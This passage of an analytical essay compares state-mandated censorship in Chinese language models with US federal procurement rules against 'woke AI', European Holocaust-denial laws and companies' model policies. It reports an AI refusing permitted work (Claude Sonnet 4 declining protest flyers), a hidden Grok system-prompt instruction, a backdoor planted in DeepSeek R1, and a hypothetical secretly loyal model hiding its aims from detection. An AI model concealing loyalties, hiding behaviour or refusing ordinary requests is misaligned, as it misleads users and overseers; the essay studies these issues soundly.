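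Known censorship is useful for studying concealment in general. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* uses Chinese models to compare ways of getting a model to tell the truth about something it has learned to hide. Most of the techniques reduced the number of falsehoods. This comparison is much harder to make with a suspected loyalty, because nobody knows what the honest answer would reveal.

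*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* recommends that models from different companies check one another's work, since a single attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. This defence works badly against mandated controls because a national law affects every company in the country. DeepSeek and Qwen could both leave out the killings of June 1989 and still agree with each other. The check needs at least one model from a country with different rules.

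### Why censorship is poor evidence of a wider loyalty

If a company trained its model to hide a massacre for Beijing's benefit, that is some evidence that it also trained the model to do other things for Beijing. The censorship shows that the state can make companies alter their models, and that those companies don't always tell foreign users what they have changed. But the published law already shows that the state has this power, so finding the censorship in one more model adds very little evidence.

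Finding censorship in a Chinese model is only weak evidence that the model also has a hidden loyalty, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2% chance that a particular model has a hidden loyalty beyond its censorship. Because the law requires censorship, she expects to find it in 98% of models with such a loyalty and in 95% of models without one. Finding it multiplies the odds of a hidden loyalty by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, which raises her estimate from 2% to about 2.06%.

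She would learn more from behaviour that the law doesn't require. Suppose the model favours Chinese bidders in comparisons like the one in Nairobi, and she expects this from 50% of models with a hidden loyalty and 5% of those without. The odds of a hidden loyalty then rise tenfold, and her estimate of its probability rises to about 17%. That would justify a much closer look, though the model might instead have learned the preference from Chinese business news.

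A better argument for the inference is that political training can spread to other subjects, as it did when Naseh and colleagues trained a Qwen model to censor Taiwan. Such training might leave a model with a general tilt towards the Chinese state, and the answers that CEIAS describes could be an early sign of this. The tilt would matter to the ministry in Nairobi whatever its cause, but it would not be a secret loyalty if nobody intended it.

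Biased opinions are also far from the loyalty that the coup researchers fear. Kwon discusses a model that researchers had given a preference for the United Kingdom, which it named when asked for its favourite country. He sees a large gap between this model and one that covertly reasons about how to advance British interests, assesses the risk of detection and tries to pass its loyalty on to later models.

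Hidden behaviour in a Chinese model does not necessarily serve Beijing. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher, acting alone, planted a backdoor in DeepSeek's R1. A lack of censorship does not make a model trustworthy either, because a state that wanted foreign governments to adopt a secretly loyal model would have good reason to let it talk freely about Tiananmen.

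## The same tests applied to other governments and to companies

"Hidden" and "loyal" are fair words for Chinese models only if people would use them for the same conduct elsewhere. Four questions make the cases comparable: who requires a content control, whom it covers, what anyone discloses about it, and whether a user can recognise an affected answer. The United States is a useful first case because its government tests Chinese models for political slant and also sets political conditions for the models it buys.

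### The American order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. Under its text, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, federal agencies may buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking means that a model must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". It must prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
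- Ideological neutrality means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

The exception at the end makes neutrality partly a matter of disclosure. Suppose a developer trains its model to favour trade unions in labour disputes and says so in a document that users can easily find. It could argue that it complies, because the order lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or test results. An agency could still reject the model, because the ban on manipulating responses has no such exception. Chinese law gives companies no comparable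 choice, because disclosing a forbidden answer doesn't make it lawful.

The order applies only to government purchases. According to its text, the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". A company that dislikes the principles can give up its federal customers and leave its model unchanged. A vendor that accepts the principles and then violates them can lose its contract if it doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable period, and it may have to pay for the model's removal.

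A company that trains a single model for all its customers might change the weights to keep a federal contract, and a student in Ohio would then get the same altered answers as an official in Washington. The company could avoid this by putting the changes in a system prompt that only the government's version uses.

Some of the pressure comes from outside procurement. At the signing, Trump encouraged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Ludwig (2026), in *Trump’s FTC Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech for “Woke AI”*, claims that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law against private companies, is moving to censor models trained to recognise historical injustices. The article appeared in Truthout, a left-wing outlet opposed to the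 administration, so the claim needs confirmation. If it is right, restrictions on AI sold to the federal government could extend to the whole market.

### What vendors must tell the government

The order left the details to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB director Vought (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy; cards describing the model, system or data; guidance for users; and a way to report answers that violate the principles.

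An agency that wants more information can ask about system prompts, the kinds of output that filters restrict, the results of bias tests and any training done outside the United States. It can also ask about changes made to comply with "any regulation from a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". For a product built on Qwen, this item covers anything Alibaba trained into the model to comply with the Chinese rules. The memo has no equivalent item for changes made to satisfy the U.S. government, though a vendor that removed a subject from a model's answers to keep a federal contract might have to reveal that under another heading, such as system prompts.

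These disclosures go to the agency that buys the model, and the memo imposes no general duty to pass them on to the model's users. The vendor may also have little to disclose. Vought acknowledges that a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate and sources closer to the developer generally have more information.

Agencies don't have to apply the memo's requirements to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, though they should check such models before use. R1 has such a licence, so an official who downloads it has no vendor to question about its trained-in controls. The memo also exempts national security systems, but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

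### From principles to contract terms

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compare its first two drafts. In the March draft, GSA named DEI as an example of a prohibited dogma and would have barred models from refusing requests because of a company's own policies. In June, GSA dropped both provisions but would have required contractors to "ensure" that a model met the principles, instead of only making commercial efforts to do so.

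Under the June draft, officials could also test a model without warning, using benchmarks they did not have to reveal beforehand. A vendor could have read the rule without knowing how officials would apply it, much as readers of the Chinese standards can't see the companies' keyword lists.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause replaced the neutrality provisions with a single duty to use "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time, as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports. A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.

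The clause took effect on 19 October. It requires contractors to disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. OMB had left that question to each agency's discretion. This is close to the disclosure that anyone deploying a Chinese model needs, but only the government receives it.

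The Pentagon's guidance is dated 20 October. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, it keeps both principles and treats compliance as mandatory, but lets officials adapt the wording to each purchase. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* adds that a contractor has 15 business days to respond if officials send it written notice of an answer that seems to break the principles.

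In December 2026 the order still applies across the federal government, but the Pentagon's neutrality language for vendors is stricter than GSA's. GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment. The OMB memo will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

### Whether neutrality is itself a political standard

Critics object that a government can't require neutrality without deciding which views are ideological. The order makes such a decision when it lists, under DEI, the incorporation of concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism.

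Suppose an analyst at the Labor Department asks a chatbot why two groups of workers earn different wages. A full answer would weigh education, occupation, region and discrimination. A vendor worried about its contract might train the model to leave out discrimination, and the analyst would get a fluent answer with no sign that anything was missing. The truth-seeking principle forbids that omission, so the vendor would have to guess which principle mattered more to the officials.

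If the vendor did this without disclosing it, the omission would be a harmful hidden function under the broad reading of the UN norm, as it would be in a Chinese model. No vendor is known to have done it. Researchers could look for such a change by putting the same questions to versions of a model from before and after the order.

Brookings, an American think tank, contrasts President Trump's order with President Biden's AI order, which warned that AI could cause new kinds of discrimination and called for accountability. It describes Trump's view as "the inverse". Both administrations worried about bias in AI, but they meant nearly opposite things by it.

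Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias. But she told FedScoop that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people", and that officials could use the phrase to exclude companies over content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says in the same article (*‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*) that an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor", though the final clause leaves less room for this than the drafts did.

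The government says it is removing a slant. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) states that the president is protecting Americans from outputs driven by ideologies such as DEI "at the cost of accuracy". The order's best example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers and Vikings, when users asked for images, which is inaccurate whatever one thinks of DEI.

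That answer works for errors of fact but less well for a concept such as unconscious bias, which psychologists still debate and an accurate model must be able to explain. Officials seem to have accepted part of the objection, since OMB restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI" and GSA later removed most of the language about ideology. A GSA spokesperson told FedScoop that the revised clause reflected the agency's engagement with outside groups.

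### Who tests the models that agencies buy

CAISI, the centre that counted Communist Party talking points in Chinese models, signed an agreement with GSA in March 2026 to help evaluate models for USAi, a platform federal agencies use to try out and adopt AI. According to GSA, CAISI will provide tools, advise on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and support hands-on tests in real government work. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) lists performance, security and functionality as the subjects of evaluation and does not mention political bias.

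If GSA asked CAISI to look for ideological content in American models, the method CAISI used on Chinese ones would be a problem, because its evaluators would have to write a list of American talking points and thereby decide which opinions count as ideology.

Vought's memo mentions another method, which uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for a speech in favour of a tax cut and another against it, then compare how well the model writes each. This doesn't require a list of wrong opinions, but somebody still has to decide which pairs deserve equal treatment, since few people would want a model to argue equally well for and against the reality of the Holocaust.

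### Laws against denying the Holocaust

Germany and France make Holocaust denial a crime. Section 130 of the German Criminal Code provides for up to five years in prison for publicly denying or playing down the Nazi genocide in a way likely to disturb the public peace. In France, the Gayssot Act of 1990 sets a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a fine of 45,000 euros for publicly disputing the existence of crimes against humanity as the Nuremberg tribunal's statute defined them. Both laws predate today's chatbots, and neither contains instructions for training a model.

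French and German laws against Holocaust denial are awkward to apply to a chatbot, because a model has no criminal intent and a private answer to one user is probably not a public statement. They are easier to apply to a post on a social network, which is public. In November 2025, Grok wrote in French on X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection, and Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of the platform. Companies with French or German users therefore have a legal reason to stop their models from denying the Holocaust. A control added for that reason is state-mandated in much the same sense as a Chinese one.

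Users lose much less under the French and German laws than under China's rules. A model complies with the French and German laws if it truthfully states that the Nazis murdered about six million Jews. It can also explain what deniers claim and why they are wrong, since German law exempts teaching, research and news reporting. A pupil in Lyon who asks about Auschwitz can lawfully get an accurate answer, while a pupil in Shanghai who asks about June 1989 will probably get one that leaves out the killings.

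This defence depends on the state being right about the history, and a later parliament could legislate on a subject where it was wrong. In 2012 France's Constitutional Council struck down a law against denying other genocides recognised by French law, which legislators had aimed at denial of the Armenian genocide. In 2022 Germany extended section 130 to the denial of other genocides and war crimes where this is likely to stir up hatred or violence. Parliaments can extend such laws, but courts can strike them down, and arguing for their repeal is not an offence.

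### Rules that companies write for themselves

Holocaust denial is legal in the United States, so an American company that trains its model not to produce it is mostly following its own policy. In Germany, the company has a legal reason to refuse. Users in Boston and Berlin may see the same refusal, and they cannot tell from it whether the law gives the company a reason to refuse.

Some companies publish policies for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec puts no topic off limits in principle and bars the model from steering users by concealing relevant facts or selectively leaving out viewpoints. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, directs Claude to give balanced information on political questions and, by default, to keep its own opinions on divisive ones to itself. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it gives no reason, and should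 not deliberately weaken an answer without saying so. A model that always followed that rule might refuse a question about a massacre, but it would not silently leave out the deaths.

These documents describe aims that a model can fail to meet. Few readers would have predicted from a commitment to balance that Anthropic's earlier model Claude Sonnet 4 would refuse to write protest flyers against Xi Jinping. The companies write the documents and largely judge for themselves whether their models comply. The documents also don't include all the training examples or filter settings behind a particular answer. The American order still gives them an official use, since a vendor can offer a specification as evidence that it has disclosed its ideological judgments.

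Other controls become public only when someone finds them. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok 3's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the company, said an employee had added it without approval.

No law required that instruction. Somebody wrote it on purpose, it protected two named people, and xAI had not announced it. While it was in place, it met the broader definition of a secret loyalty more clearly than most Chinese censorship or Grok 4's later searches for Musk's opinions. It was also easier to remove than a control trained into the model.

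### The cases side by side

| Case | Who requires the control | Whom it covers | What outsiders can learn | Can a user recognise an affected answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbots in China | the state | everyone who uses them in mainland China | the rules, but not the keywords or test questions | a refusal, but seldom an omission |
| Chinese weights used abroad | the developer, largely because of Chinese law at home | anyone who uses a product built on them | little from the developer, more from independent tests | a refusal, but seldom an omission |
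| Models sold to US agencies | the federal government, as a buyer | agencies and the people who use their chatbots | the principles, while vendors' documents go to the agency | a refusal, but seldom an omission |
| Holocaust denial in Germany and France | the state | everyone who speaks in public there | the laws and the courts' judgments | usually, and the accurate account stays available |
| Published company rules | the company | users of its models | the aims, but not all the training behind them | a refusal, and an omission only if the model admits it |
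| Unpublished company instructions | the company or an employee | users of its models | nothing until someone finds them | rarely |

China's rules differ in kind from the others because they punish dissent. The authorities can suspend a service over answers that harm the nation's image. An American vendor can lose a contract over ideological content, but the order doesn't forbid a model to criticise the president. Germany and France imprison people for denying grave crimes, but their citizens remain free to attack the government.

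Coverage is another difference in kind, but it groups the cases differently. The American order applies only to what the government buys, so citizens can use any model they like at home. Chinese rules apply to every generative AI service offered to the mainland public. The German and French laws are closer to China's in this respect because they apply to all public speech, though they cover far fewer subjects.

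The remaining differences are of degree. "Unsolicited ideological content" is about as poorly defined as harm to the nation's image, but the Chinese list has many more categories. GSA's contractors must disclose changes made for foreign governments. That is more than DeepSeek has told its users, but the public may never see these disclosures.

One difference between the American and Chinese approaches is that the American one is limited to government purchases. That difference would disappear if the Federal Trade Commission began to penalise companies for the political content of their public chatbots. Whether the commission was punishing dissent would then depend on which answers it penalised.
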